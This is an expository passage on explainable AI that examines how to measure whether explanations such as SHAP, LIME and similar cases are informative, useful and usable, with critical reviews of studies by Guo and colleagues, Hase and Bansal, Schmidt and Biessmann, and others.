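Lipton observes that people often use a model as an adviser. The model is trained only to reduce errors, but its users want information they can combine with what they already know. He compares this to a doctoral student who asks her adviser where to submit a paper. If the adviser only names a conference, the student can't do much with the answer, even if it is right. If the adviser adds that the conference prefers theoretical work, a student whose best result is experimental has a reason to look elsewhere.

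An explanation can be informative without describing how the model works. In Lipton's example, a diagnosis model shows a doctor similar past cases, which may help even if they don't reveal how the model reached its diagnosis.

Some authors use "informativeness" to mean usefulness. Here, informativeness is how much relevant information an explanation gives its reader about a stated question or decision, and usefulness is the measured gain from giving people the explanation. The two can differ because an explanation can contain the answer in a form that few readers manage to use.

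Whether an explanation is informative also depends on what the reader wants to know. A doctor wants to know about the world, such as whether a patient is ill, while a developer may want to know about the model, such as what its output would be if the input changed. For the pneumonia model that gave asthmatic patients a lower risk, a chart showing that asthma reduced the estimate would accurately inform the developer but mislead a doctor who took it to mean that asthma protects people from pneumonia.

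### What information is worth to a decision

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) measures information about the world by how much it could improve a decision. The researcher first specifies a decision task: the possible states of the world, how probable each is beforehand, the available actions, and a utility function that scores each action in each state. In the paper's main example, a doctor decides whether to do a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if it finds disease and 0 if it doesn't. Skipping it scores 0.5 either way, because nobody then learns whether the patient is ill. A biopsy is therefore worthwhile only if the probability of disease is above 0.5.

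Suppose there are four equally common types of patient, with probabilities of disease of 0.9 (type A), 0.3 (B), 0.3 (C) and 0.1 (D). An ideal doctor knows these probabilities and always chooses the action with the higher expected score. The doctor's average score when observing some information *V* is

$$R_V=\mathbb{E}_{v}\Bigl[\max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[u(a,s)\mid V=v\bigr]\Bigr],$$

where *a* is the action, *s* is the state and *u* is the utility function. Without any information about the individual patient, the doctor has to treat everyone alike. This gives the baseline:

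$$R_\varnothing=\max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[u(a,s)\bigr]$$

On average, 40% of the patients are ill, so biopsying everyone would score 0.40 and biopsying no one would score 0.50, which is therefore the baseline. If the doctor can tell a patient's type from their features, the doctor can biopsy only type A, for an average score of (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5)/4 = 0.60. Guo and colleagues call this score the benchmark.

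An explanation might only separate types A and B from types C and D. The average probability of disease is 0.6 in the first pair and 0.2 in the second, so a doctor who saw only the explanation would biopsy types A and B.

| What the ideal doctor knows | Who gets a biopsy | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Only that 40% of patients are ill | Nobody | 0.50 |
| The explanation | A and B | 0.55 |
| The features | A | 0.60 |
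| The features and the explanation | A | 0.60 |

Guo and colleagues call the difference between the benchmark and the baseline, 0.10, the theoretic value of explanation. The name is slightly misleading, because the calculation doesn't involve any explanation. The value measures how much the decision can benefit from telling patients apart. They consider this an advantage, since researchers can use the value to avoid testing explanations on decisions where there is little to gain. They then divide the 0.10 into the part that the explanation conveys on its own (0.05) and the part that the doctor still has to get from the features (0.05).

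### Why an ideal doctor needs no explanation

The last row of the table illustrates a general result, which Guo and colleagues call Proposition 1. If *X* is the features, *Ŷ* the model's prediction and *Z* an explanation computed from them, then

$$R_{X\cup\hat Y\cup Z}=R_{X\cup\hat Y}.$$

The proof uses a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, which says that if someone can produce one piece of information from another, the original is at least as valuable for every decision. A doctor who has the features and the prediction could compute the explanation, so receiving it can't raise the best possible score. It can't lower that score either, because the doctor could ignore it. By the same argument, the prediction is redundant for an ideal doctor who has all the model's inputs. LIME's random sampling doesn't change this result, because the random numbers are unrelated to whether the patient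 is ill.

Explanations may still be useful, because the proof assumes an ideal doctor who already knows the probability of disease for every combination of features. A real doctor doesn't know all these probabilities, and the model may have learned from far more patients than the doctor will ever see. The proposition does show that anyone who expects an explanation to help must be assuming that its reader can't extract everything from the features.

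An explanation can make information easier for a person to use without adding any new information. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of an intercepted message that someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt. Decrypting it adds no information in the standard mathematical sense, but creates information that readers with limited computing power can use. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) applies the idea to the inputs of machine-learning models, where processing an input can make a label easier to predict without adding any information about it.

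Guo and colleagues describe two ways in which a doctor might fall short of the ideal. One doctor may get a blurred version of the information in the features, for example by overlooking something in a long record. An explanation helps this doctor if its connection with the disease is easier to use than the connection between the features and the disease. Another doctor may estimate the probabilities correctly but choose carelessly, perhaps for lack of time. This doctor could check whether the features highlighted by SHAP or LIME match their own understanding, and accept the prediction if they do. But that check depends on the explanation being faithful, and the doctors in Han and colleagues' experiment did not insist on faithfulness.

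Someone who knows nothing about how the features, predictions and disease are related can't benefit in either way. They would need an explanation that directly conveys something about the disease, such as the probability that the prediction is right.

### What the doctor already knows

An informative explanation may only repeat what its reader already knows. To measure this, Guo and colleagues collect people's decisions without the explanation and calculate how well an ideal decision-maker could do from those decisions alone. They assume that any information people use affects their decisions. The benchmark minus this score is the human-complementary value, or how much valuable information people's decisions leave out.

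Suppose a real doctor performs biopsies on types A and B. An ideal decision-maker who saw only these decisions would score 0.55, so the human-complementary value is 0.05. The explanation that separates A and B from C and D is not informative to this doctor, who already makes that distinction. A different explanation, which separates A and C from B and D, is equally informative alone, also scoring 0.55. But it is informative to this doctor too, because combining it with the doctor's decisions would identify all four types and raise the score to 0.60.

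Sometimes the doctor has information that isn't among the model's features, perhaps from examining the patient. Guo and colleagues therefore check whether adding people's decisions to the features raises the benchmark, and use the higher figure if it does.

The behavioural value is the change in people's actual average score when they receive the explanation. This is what usefulness means here, and researchers normally measure it with a randomised experiment. It can be negative, and it can exceed the theoretic value if people without the explanation do worse than the baseline. For example, doctors who performed biopsies on everyone would score 0.40, so an explanation that raised their score to 0.55 would have a behavioural value of 0.15. But telling them only that 40% of patients are ill could have raised it to 0.50. Guo and colleagues regard such a result as a sign of a badly designed task.

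### LIME, SHAP and similar cases on chest X-rays

Guo and colleagues applied the biopsy scores to MIMIC, a collection of hospital records and chest X-rays. Patients counted as ill if blood tests indicated cardiac dysfunction. The theoretic value was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the baseline, so explanations could potentially help. The researchers trained a model to predict the disease from the X-rays and compared four explanations of its predictions: LIME, SHAP, the most similar case with the same predicted label, and the most similar case with a different predicted label.

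By themselves, both kinds of similar case conveyed more about the disease than LIME or SHAP did, which fits Lipton's example of the diagnosis model. But all four conveyed much less than the X-rays, and none added much to the human decisions.

This last finding is weak evidence about doctors, because the researchers derived the decisions themselves by applying a rule to findings in radiologists' reports, such as an enlarged heart. The human-complementary value was about 0.12, almost the same as the theoretic value, which implies that the derived decisions were hardly better than the baseline. That may only be because the rule failed to capture what the radiologists knew.

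The benchmark is an approximation. Every X-ray is unique, so a program that looked up each image in the data would find one patient and appear to predict the diagnosis with certainty. To avoid this, Guo and colleagues grouped similar images and estimated the probability of disease for each group. A doctor looking at the original image could therefore do better than the supposed maximum. The researchers acknowledge this and recommend that follow-up experiments give people the grouped information, although it is unclear how a radiologist would read a group of X-rays.

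The four explanations may also rank differently in practice, as Guo and colleagues point out. A statement of the model's overall accuracy is the same for every patient, so by itself it can't separate the ill from the healthy, but it could still help a doctor decide when to rely on their own knowledge instead. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example of information that is valuable only in combination. In the example, a state depends only on whether two coins land the same way up, so seeing one coin doesn't help someone infer the state unless they also see the other.

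### Could the framework have predicted earlier results?

Guo, Ustun and Hullman also reanalysed two published experiments in which people classified text with the help of an AI. In one, by Lai and Tan, participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Without explanations, their decisions contained little information beyond the baseline. Heatmaps highlighting influential words and examples of similar reviews each conveyed 40–50% of the theoretic value on its own, and both could add to what people already knew. The heatmaps raised accuracy by 10 percentage points and the examples by 8.

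In the other experiment, by Bansal and colleagues, participants judged whether reviews of books and beer were positive. They could already do this fairly well. Nearly all the explanations had almost no human-complementary information, and accuracy changed by −2 to +1 percentage points. Guo and colleagues argue that their analysis would have predicted this failure before the experiment. The calculation uses only decisions that people made without explanations, but Guo and colleagues already knew the results, so the prediction still needs to be tested on a new experiment.

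In the hotel reviews, however, even heatmaps that highlighted random words raised accuracy by 7 points, with a 95% interval of 3 to 10. For the real heatmaps, the interval was 7 to 13. Random highlights contain no information about whether a review is genuine, so some of the real heatmaps' benefit may have come from something other than information, such as encouraging people to read more carefully.

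### ILIV-SHAP: highlighting what people miss

If researchers can measure what people's decisions leave out, they can try to design explanations that draw attention to it. Guo, Hartline and colleagues looked for such gaps in an experiment by Groh and colleagues, in which participants judged whether videos were deepfakes. Of all the clues, a flickering face had the most value that unaided participants failed to use, whereas the AI used it well. After seeing the AI's prediction, participants used more of this value, but they still left much more unused than the AI did. The prediction alone was evidently not enough to convey what the AI had picked up from the video.

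Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, developed a version of SHAP for this purpose. Ordinary SHAP divides a prediction among the features. Their method, ILIV-SHAP, divides the benefit of adding the prediction to what people already decide. (ILIV stands for "instance-level agent-complementary information value".) It keeps the Shapley formula, but replaces *v*(*S*), the model's expected output when only the features in *S* are known, with

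$$v_{\text{ILIV}}(S)=r\bigl(v(S);D\bigr)-r(\varnothing;D).$$

*D* is a record of decisions that people made without the AI. The first term is the expected payoff of an ideal decision-maker who sees both *v*(*S*) and *D*, and the second is the expected payoff from *D* alone. Both are averages over cases where the model's full prediction matches the current case's. If a feature strongly affects the prediction but people already take it fully into account, it will have a large SHAP value and a small ILIV-SHAP value.

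To test the method, the researchers recruited 421 people in the United States through the online recruitment site Prolific. Each person estimated the prices of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, first alone and then with an AI's prediction. They saw six features of each house, but the researchers relabelled two of them (the year of remodelling and the quality of materials) as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and changed their scales. One AI used all six features, so it had information that participants could hardly use themselves. The other used only the four readable features. The researchers added noise to the first AI's inputs so that both were about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%.

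Participants saw no explanation, a SHAP value for each feature, or SHAP values with highlights on the features where ILIV-SHAP was large. The table gives the average reduction in percentage error from participants' first estimates, in percentage points.

| Explanation | AI with six features | AI with four features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.96 | 6.33 |
| SHAP | 5.88 | 6.22 |
| SHAP with ILIV-SHAP highlights | 6.94 | 5.31 |

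For the AI with six features, the highlights improved people's estimates by about one percentage point more than SHAP alone (*p* = 0.002) or no explanation (*p* = 0.010). SHAP alone didn't help with either AI. For the AI with four features, people who saw the highlights improved by about a percentage point less than those who saw no explanation. The paper's claim that ILIV-SHAP improves decisions is true only for the six-feature AI, which had substantial information to add.

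The statistical evidence is also weaker than these *p*-values suggest, because the tests treat each participant's 12 answers as independent. The paper also claims that the AI with more complementary information helped people more. Over all three explanations, however, the difference was small (6.24 against 5.96 points, *p* = 0.555), and without explanations it was reversed. Guo, Wu and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept, because they deliberately hid information from participants so that the AI could supply it. They also note that ILIV-SHAP doesn't solve the underlying problems of SHAP.

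### When nobody knows the utility function

All these calculations require a utility function, and people often can't provide one. Doctors may, for example, consider a missed disease worse in a younger patient than an older one. Guo, Ustun and Hullman respond by considering many decision problems at once. When the state is either yes or no, every utility function is equivalent to a combination of simple ones, each with a threshold μ. The decision-maker takes one action if the probability of the state is below μ and another if it is above. In the biopsy example, the threshold is 0.5. The worst-case value of the features is the smallest gain at any threshold:

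$$\text{robust-}\Delta=\min_{\mu\in[0,1]}\Bigl(R_X^{u_\mu}-R_\varnothing^{u_\mu}\Bigr)$$

In the biopsy example, changing the score for not performing a biopsy changes the threshold. If that score is 0.4, the features are worth 0.125. At 0.5 they are worth 0.10, and at 0.2 or 0.8 only 0.025. If the score is below 0.1, the doctor should perform a biopsy on everyone, and if it is above 0.9, on nobody, so the features are worth nothing. Taken literally, the worst-case formula always gives zero, because no information can improve a decision when the threshold is 0 or 1. To get a meaningful worst case, a researcher has to consider only thresholds that doctors might plausibly hold.

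The analysis works better for comparing two sources of information. If one is at least as valuable as the other at every threshold, it is at least as valuable for every utility function. Guo, Wu and colleagues used this result to compare five models that predict cardiac dysfunction from chest X-rays. VisionTransformer had the highest information value at every threshold they tested, so a hospital could prefer it on this measure without agreeing on how serious each kind of mistake is.

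Often neither of two explanations is better in every case. Suppose one explanation separates patient types A and B from C and D, while another separates A from everyone else. If skipping the biopsy scores 0.5, the second explanation is better, at 0.60 against 0.55. If skipping it scores 0.22, the first is better, at 0.41 against 0.40. We therefore can't tell which explanation is more informative without knowing more about what doctors want.

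The worst-case analysis covers disagreement about how to weigh the listed outcomes, but not outcomes that nobody listed. It also requires a state that someone can eventually record. A researcher can check later whether a patient was ill, but there may be no record of whether a refused applicant was treated fairly.

### Detecting how a model was trained

The same framework can measure information about a model if the state to be discovered is a fact about the model. Guo, Ustun and Hullman give an example from mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a neural network. They trained one language model on toxic internet comments and another on non-toxic ones. The task was to tell from a prompt and the generated text whether the model that wrote the text had been trained on toxic comments.

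The explanations came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down a model's internal activity into patterns that are often easier to interpret. Qwen3-14B, a general-purpose language model, described each pattern in words. The researchers then compared explanations that used one to five of the most important patterns. The information in the explanations increased up to three patterns, then levelled off about 4% below the theoretical value.

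Explanations with one or two patterns did not improve accuracy. Three patterns raised it by 2 percentage points, four by 3 and five by 4. Guo and colleagues conclude that most of the available information went unused and suggest training people to use it better. But Qwen3-14B made the decisions as well as writing the descriptions, and no people took part, so the results measure how well one language model used the descriptions.

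Proposition 1 assumes that anyone with the features and the prediction could compute the explanation, so it may not apply to tasks such as identifying which of two models produced a text. The models' internal activity may differ in ways the text doesn't reveal, and an explanation based on that activity could inform even an ideal reasoner.

### Predicting what the model will do

Simulatability is a more common test of what people have learned about a model. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe two forms of it. In forward simulation, people predict the model's output, and in counterfactual simulation, they say what change to the input would alter that output.

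Hase and Bansal (2020) pointed out in *Evaluating Explainable AI* that an explanation can give away the answer to the forward test. LIME, for example, displays the model's approximate probability for the input it explains, so a participant can read off the prediction. Hase and Bansal therefore tested people on inputs other than the ones explained. They also compared people's answers before and after seeing explanations, and required an answer for every input. They chose equal numbers of inputs that the model got right and wrong, so that participants could not do well just by working out the correct answer and assuming the model would agree.

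In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predicted its output on new inputs. They studied the same examples again, this time with explanations, and repeated their predictions. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input, the model's output and an edited version of the input, and predicted the output for the edited version. They then did this again with explanations of the original outputs.

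The 32 participants were undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One model judged whether sentences from film reviews were positive, and the other predicted from a table of personal data whether someone earned more than $50,000. Besides LIME, Hase and Bansal tested:

- Anchor, which finds a rule that nearly guarantees the same prediction
- Decision Boundary, which makes small edits until the prediction changes
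- Prototype, a model that classifies inputs by their similarity to typical cases and displays the closest one
- Composite, a combination of all four

The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points. The last two columns regroup the same answers by type of test, and an asterisk marks *p* < 0.05.

| Method | Film reviews | Income | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
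| LIME | 0.99 | 11.25* | 5.70 | 5.25 |
| Anchor | 1.71 | 5.01 | 0.86 | 5.66 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.93 | 5.27 | −0.92 | 2.48 |
| Prototype | 3.68 | 1.68 | −2.64 | 9.53* |
| Composite | 3.80 | 0.33 | −2.07 | 7.36 |

LIME helped people predict the income model's outputs, and Prototype helped in the counterfactual test. Even these results are uncertain. With 20 comparisons, about one p-value would be expected to fall below 0.05 by chance. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations, but participants had also seen the same material twice, and no group repeated the test without explanations. The 95% intervals extend roughly 8 to 13 points on either side of each estimate, so most of the methods could still have moderate benefits.

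An explanation can describe one prediction without helping people predict the next. In one example, the model judged a review positive that called a film "bittersweet" and "rich with human events", but judged it negative when these words were changed to "teary" and "vibrant with devoid events". Anchor had identified "bittersweet" as sufficient for the positive prediction, which did not indicate what the model would predict without that word. LIME had given small weights to the words that changed, so participants had no reason to expect a different prediction. After seeing explanations, participants gave only 7 correct answers out of 13.

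Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the model "thought what it did". LIME received the highest average rating for film reviews, although it had barely improved people's predictions there. In the counterfactual test, Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings were associated with more accurate predictions. The estimated difference in accuracy between a rating of 5 and a rating of 4 ranged from −2.9 to +5.2 points for film reviews, and from −2.6 to +5.3 for income. A weak relationship is therefore still possible, but a researcher who only asked for ratings would learn little about how well people could predict the model.

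Some participants found it hard to remember the examples during the forward test, so part of the problem may have been memory rather than uninformative explanations. To address this, *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) had participants alternate between studying examples and answering questions. It also cites a 2018 study by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, in which highlighting parts of an image did not help people predict a model's answers to questions about it. Researchers have since run simulatability tests on language models.

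### Bits per second

Schmidt and Biessmann (2019), in *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems*, wanted a single number that would reward both speed and accuracy. Their information transfer rate is

$$\text{ITR}=\frac{I(\hat Y_H,\hat Y_{ML})}{t},$$

where *Ŷ<sub>H</sub>* is people's answers, *Ŷ<sub>ML</sub>* is the model's predictions and *t* is the average response time in seconds. *I* is the mutual information, which measures how much one can learn about the predictions from the answers:

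$$I(\hat Y_H,\hat Y_{ML})=\sum_{h,m}p(h,m)\log_2\frac{p(h,m)}{p(h)\,p(m)}$$

Here *h* is a person's answer and *m* is the model's prediction. The mutual information is one bit per answer if the model predicts "positive" half the time and people's answers always match, and zero if the answers are unrelated to the predictions.

Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk assigned books to nine categories and judged whether IMDb film reviews were positive. Each text had either no highlights or three highlighted words, chosen by LIME or by COVAR, a simpler method that selects the words whose presence varies most closely with the model's predictions across the data set. The workers gave the label they thought was correct and did not know that a model was involved.

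| Measure | No highlights | LIME | COVAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books: bits per second about the model's predictions | 0.156 | 0.179 | 0.189 |
| Books: bits per second about the correct labels | 0.165 | 0.187 | 0.197 |
| Film reviews: bits per second about the model's predictions | 0.020 | 0.045 | 0.072 |
| Film reviews: bits per second about the correct labels | 0.028 | 0.047 | 0.060 |

COVAR did better than LIME on both tasks and took about a fiftieth of the time to compute. In a separate test on books, random highlights reduced the rate by 4.5% compared with no highlights, so what was highlighted seems to have mattered.

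Schmidt and Biessmann claim that explanations can more than double productivity, based on the rise from 0.028 to 0.060 for film reviews. Accuracy rose from 78.0% to 84.5%, and the average time fell from 8.9 to 6.7 seconds. The improvement looks larger in bits because mutual information rises faster than accuracy in this range. If both labels are equally common and mistakes are equally likely either way, an answer conveys about 0.24 bits at 78% accuracy and about 0.38 bits at 84.5%. An employer who pays for labels would probably care more about accuracy and time.

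Unlike Hase and Bansal, Schmidt and Biessmann tested people on the same texts they had explained. If the highlighted words are "hilarious" and "recommendation", a worker can guess the label without learning anything about how the model would treat another review. The rate also doesn't distinguish agreement from consistent disagreement, since a worker who always gave the opposite of the model's answer would achieve the maximum mutual information.

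Mutual information doesn't require a utility function, so it can be used when preferences are unknown, but it doesn't measure how valuable the information is. In the biopsy example, separating type C patients from type D gives some information about who is ill, but that information has no value to the doctor at a threshold of 0.5, because neither type should have a biopsy.

Schmidt and Biessmann build a measure of trust from the same quantities:

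$$\bar T=\frac{\text{ITR}_{\hat Y_{ML}}}{\text{ITR}_{Y}}$$

The numerator is the rate calculated with the model's predictions, and the denominator is the rate calculated with the correct labels *Y*. A value above 1 means that people's answers carry more information about the model's predictions than about the correct labels, which Schmidt and Biessmann interpret as too much trust. For books, the values were close to 0.95 with or without explanations. For film reviews, they were 0.71 without highlights, 0.96 with LIME and 1.22 with COVAR. COVAR, the method that did best on information transfer, therefore also led people to repeat the model's mistakes.

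The measure is only the ratio of the two amounts of mutual information, because both rates are divided by the same average response time, which cancels out. So it doesn't capture how long people take to decide, although it is described as capturing that as well as how often they agree with the model. It also doesn't measure trust as a willingness to depend on a model, because the workers didn't know there was one. It does show that highlighted words can pull people's answers towards a model's errors without their realising it, which is worth knowing.

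## When is an explanation usable?

Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition of usability, which they illustrate with a knob for adjusting the lighting of an image, covers whether information helps users accomplish a task, but not how long they take or how much effort they need. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) takes both into account. In ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), part 11 of the standard ISO 9241, usability is the extent to which specified users can achieve specified goals with a product "with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction in a specified context of use". The standard defines each of these terms:

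- Effectiveness is how accurately and completely users achieve their goals.
- Efficiency is the resources they use, such as time, effort and money, in relation to the results.
- Satisfaction is how far their physical, cognitive and emotional responses meet their needs and expectations.
- The context of use is the combination of users, goals, tasks, resources and environment.

ISO regards usability as a result of using a product, not an attribute of it. The claim that SHAP charts are usable is therefore incomplete without details of who used them, for what purpose and under what conditions.

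An explanation can be usable in this sense without being useful. For example, a loan officer might read a SHAP chart quickly, correctly and comfortably, but still make the same decisions as without it.

### Forty attributions in thirty seconds

A hospital doctor might have thirty seconds to decide whether to call the intensive care team. A model estimates a 0.30 probability that the patient will deteriorate overnight, and a chart lists forty correctly calculated SHAP values in alphabetical order. The largest is +0.12, for a high potassium reading. The doctor knows that the laboratory spoiled that blood sample, so the estimate is probably too high. But the doctor would have only three-quarters of a second to read each value, and may not reach potassium in time.

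The chart is informative, because the ideal decision-maker Guo and colleagues describe would use the potassium value wherever it appeared. It is still unusable for this doctor. Sorting the values by size and showing only the top five would solve the problem, but it could hide a large combined contribution from the rest. If the other 35 values averaged +0.004, they would add up to +0.14, more than potassium's contribution. A sixth bar showing their total would at least alert the doctor to the omission.

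Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that time limits and expertise affect what kind of explanation people need. A doctor at a bedside has to understand an explanation quickly, while a scientist or a person checking for discrimination may be willing to spend hours on it. A chart of forty values may therefore be usable for an auditor with a free afternoon but not for the doctor.

### Success, time and effort

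The most direct measure of effectiveness is task success, the share of participants who complete a task. This share depends on what the researcher counts as completion, since displaying a chart is easier than interpreting it correctly. To measure efficiency, researchers can record how long participants take. They can also measure mental effort with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which participants rate how demanding a task was, how hard they worked and how frustrated they felt.

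Measuring only accuracy can miss a usability problem. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, describe an experiment in which Narayanan and colleagues made explanations more complex, for example by lengthening them or introducing more concepts. People became slower and less satisfied, but not necessarily less accurate. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) reports that Lage and colleagues also found lower satisfaction with more complex explanations. The extra time might not matter to someone with no deadline, but a doctor with thirty seconds would have to decide before finishing the explanation.

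### Three questionnaires

Researchers usually measure satisfaction by asking people how much they agree with each statement in a list, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Three questionnaires are common in research on explanations.

| Questionnaire | What people rate | Sample statement | Possible scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| System Usability Scale | A whole system | "I found the system very cumbersome to use" | 0 to 100 |
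| Explanation Satisfaction Scale | An explanation of how a system works | "This explanation of how the tool works has sufficient detail" | 1 to 5 per statement |
| System Causability Scale | An explanation and its interface | "I could change the level of detail on demand" | 0.20 to 1.00 |

John Brooke created the System Usability Scale in 1986 for software and other products. Its ten statements alternate between praise and complaint. If *r<sub>i</sub>* is a person's answer to statement *i*, the score is

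$$\text{SUS}=2.5\Bigl[\sum_{i\ \text{odd}}(r_i-1)+\sum_{i\ \text{even}}(5-r_i)\Bigr].$$

People often misread a System Usability Scale score as a percentage. *Measuring the Quality of Explanations* (Holzinger, Carrington and Müller, 2019) gives the average score as about 68. The scale's statements are about the whole system, so a good score for software that includes SHAP charts may have little to do with the charts.

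Holzinger and colleagues adapted this questionnaire into the System Causability Scale. They define causability as how far an explanation gives its user a specified level of causal understanding "with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction", a phrase borrowed from ISO. People rate ten statements, and the score is the sum of their ratings divided by 50. Someone who is neutral on every statement therefore gives a score of 0.60, which could look like mild approval. For example, one doctor's ratings of a tool that estimates a patient's ten-year risk of heart disease added up to 43, giving a score of 0.86.

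One statement on this scale is "I found the explanations helped me to understand causality". A doctor who wrongly concluded from the pneumonia model that asthma protects patients could strongly agree with it, which would raise the score.

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues introduced the Explanation Satisfaction Scale in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018). Its eight statements concern understanding, satisfaction, detail, completeness, knowing how to use the tool, usefulness for the person's goals, the tool's accuracy, and knowing when to trust it. To test whether the scale distinguishes good explanations from bad ones, the researchers had eight volunteers rate explanations of familiar technologies such as cruise control. The bad explanations were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some false statements. The good explanations scored 42.75 on average, and the bad ones 30.00.

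Hoffman and colleagues conclude that the scale is valid, but the evidence is thin. The difference missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* < 0.08 rather than 0.05). Also, eight answers from 1 to 5 can't total more than 40, so the volunteers must have used a longer version of the questionnaire or a different scoring rule.

People who tend to agree with whatever they read will distort the results of two of these questionnaires. Someone who strongly agrees with everything on the System Usability Scale scores only 50, because its negative statements offset the positive ones. The same answers would give the maximum score on the other two, where every statement is positive. Hoffman and colleagues' draft included one negative statement, that the explanation contained irrelevant details, but they removed it because many reviewers found it confusing.

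*The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025) notes that the creators of the usability and causability scales put brevity ahead of validity. It offers a questionnaire about how well people understand each of a model's features, so that designers can adapt explanations to their users in advance.

### What a satisfaction score cannot show

Hoffman and colleagues define explanation satisfaction as the degree to which users *feel* that they understand the system. Users may be wrong that they understand it, and a satisfaction score can't show whether they are. Hase and Bansal's participants, for example, gave LIME the highest ratings for film reviews, although it barely helped them predict the model's output. A satisfaction score also can't establish that an explanation is faithful or that it improved anyone's decisions.

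*Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) argues that explanations should raise trust and satisfaction only where justified. A higher score on either is therefore not always an improvement. A clear explanation of a badly flawed model might reasonably leave people dissatisfied.

Asking people more questions may not separate the criteria. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), people rated explanations in 30 scenarios for satisfaction, trust, completeness and several other qualities. Explanations that scored well on one quality tended to score well on the others. These qualities may really go together, but people may also form one general impression and repeat it in every answer. The overlap makes it harder to claim from such ratings that a method is both trusted and usable.

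Researchers can test whether people who feel they understand a system can also predict what it does. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) introduces a questionnaire with six statements, such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give", and examines how the average score relates to whether people predict the system correctly. But even correct prediction may not be enough. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, 2025) cites research in which neither satisfaction nor tests of understanding reliably predicted how much an explanation helps people working with an AI. Those researchers recommended measuring how well the person and the AI perform together instead.

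### Eleven requirements for developers

ISO's definition doesn't tell developers how to make an explanation usable. Sokol and Flach (2019), in *Explainability Fact Sheets*, offer more specific guidance. They propose that every explanation method should come with a fact sheet covering five dimensions: the models and data it works with, how people interact with it, its usability, its safety (including what it reveals about private data) and how researchers have validated it. They filled in a sheet for LIME as an example. The usability dimension has eleven requirements:

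- **Soundness:** the explanation is true to the model, which is faithfulness in the terms used here.
- **Completeness:** it also holds for cases other than the one it explains.
- **Contextfullness:** it comes with the conditions under which it holds.
- **Interactiveness:** users can ask for more detail or a different comparison.
- **Actionability:** it points to something users can change. An applicant can repay a loan but can't become younger.
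- **Chronology:** it favours recent causes. If an applicant has three loans and repaying any one would be enough, people find it most natural to blame the latest.
- **Coherence:** it fits what users already know.
- **Novelty:** it tells them something they didn't expect.
- **Complexity:** it suits their skills and background.
- **Personalisation:** it takes account of what each user knows.
- **Parsimony:** it gives as few reasons as possible.

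The doctor's chart of forty values isn't parsimonious. Interactiveness might help, because the doctor could start with five values and ask for the rest if there were time. Other requirements conflict, since an explanation that fits everything a user believes can't also surprise them. Sokol and Flach recommend coherence only where the user's beliefs are correct, and they warn that people tend to ignore information that contradicts their beliefs.

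Sokol and Flach's requirements describe the explanation, whereas ISO's usability describes what happens when someone uses it. A developer could assess soundness or parsimony without watching anyone try the method, but wouldn't know how many users misread the chart or how long they took. Finding that out takes the user studies that Sokol and Flach place under validation. When a study asks people to choose the best of several explanations, they advise letting participants reject them all, since the winner might still be useless.

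### What practitioners did with the tools

Two studies in 2020 examined how people who build models for a living use explanations. In one, Hong and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies in fields such as banking, healthcare and transport. Seventeen were data scientists or machine-learning engineers. The researchers distinguished three roles: model builders, "model breakers", who check a model for faults, and model consumers, who use its output. The work also differed depending on whether teams were planning a model, building it or putting it into use.

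The practitioners described explanations as a way to build trust between colleagues as well as trust in models. A data scientist might use a SHAP chart to look for faults and later show it to a product manager who has to approve the model. Because their tasks differ, the chart could be usable for one but not the other. Hong and colleagues recruited people through their own contacts and those contacts' suggestions, and mostly interviewed builders. The interviews are therefore better evidence of how builders see other people's needs than of what those people can do with an explanation.

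Kaur and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, studied whether data scientists could use interpretability tools to uncover common problems. They identified these problems in six pilot interviews, watched 11 data scientists work with the tools, and then surveyed 197 more people to see how widely the results held. The two tools were the SHAP software package and InterpretML's version of a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature and can therefore be read directly, without a post hoc method.

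The data scientists often misread the tools and trusted their output too much, even though they had more technical knowledge than most people who receive explanations. So people can misread even a readable model. Both studies describe the tools and working practices of 2020, and the software has changed since then.

### Explanations without programming

More recently, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) gave explanations to people who don't necessarily program. In *Explaining AI Without Code*, they added three explanation methods to DashAI, free software for training models through menus and buttons. The methods are Kernel SHAP, partial dependence plots, which show how the prediction changes as one feature changes, and permutation feature importance, which shuffles a feature's values and measures how much worse the model performs.

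Ten novices and ten experts in machine learning used the software to explain a model that predicts which customers will leave a company. They first watched a video on how to configure and interpret the explanations. Half then worked through the methods one at a time, while the other half used them together.

| Task | Success |
|---|---|
| Open the explanation screen | 100% |
| Produce and interpret permutation importance | 100% |
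| Produce and interpret a partial dependence plot | 90% |
| Produce and interpret a Kernel SHAP explanation | 80% |
| Compare all three methods | 90% |

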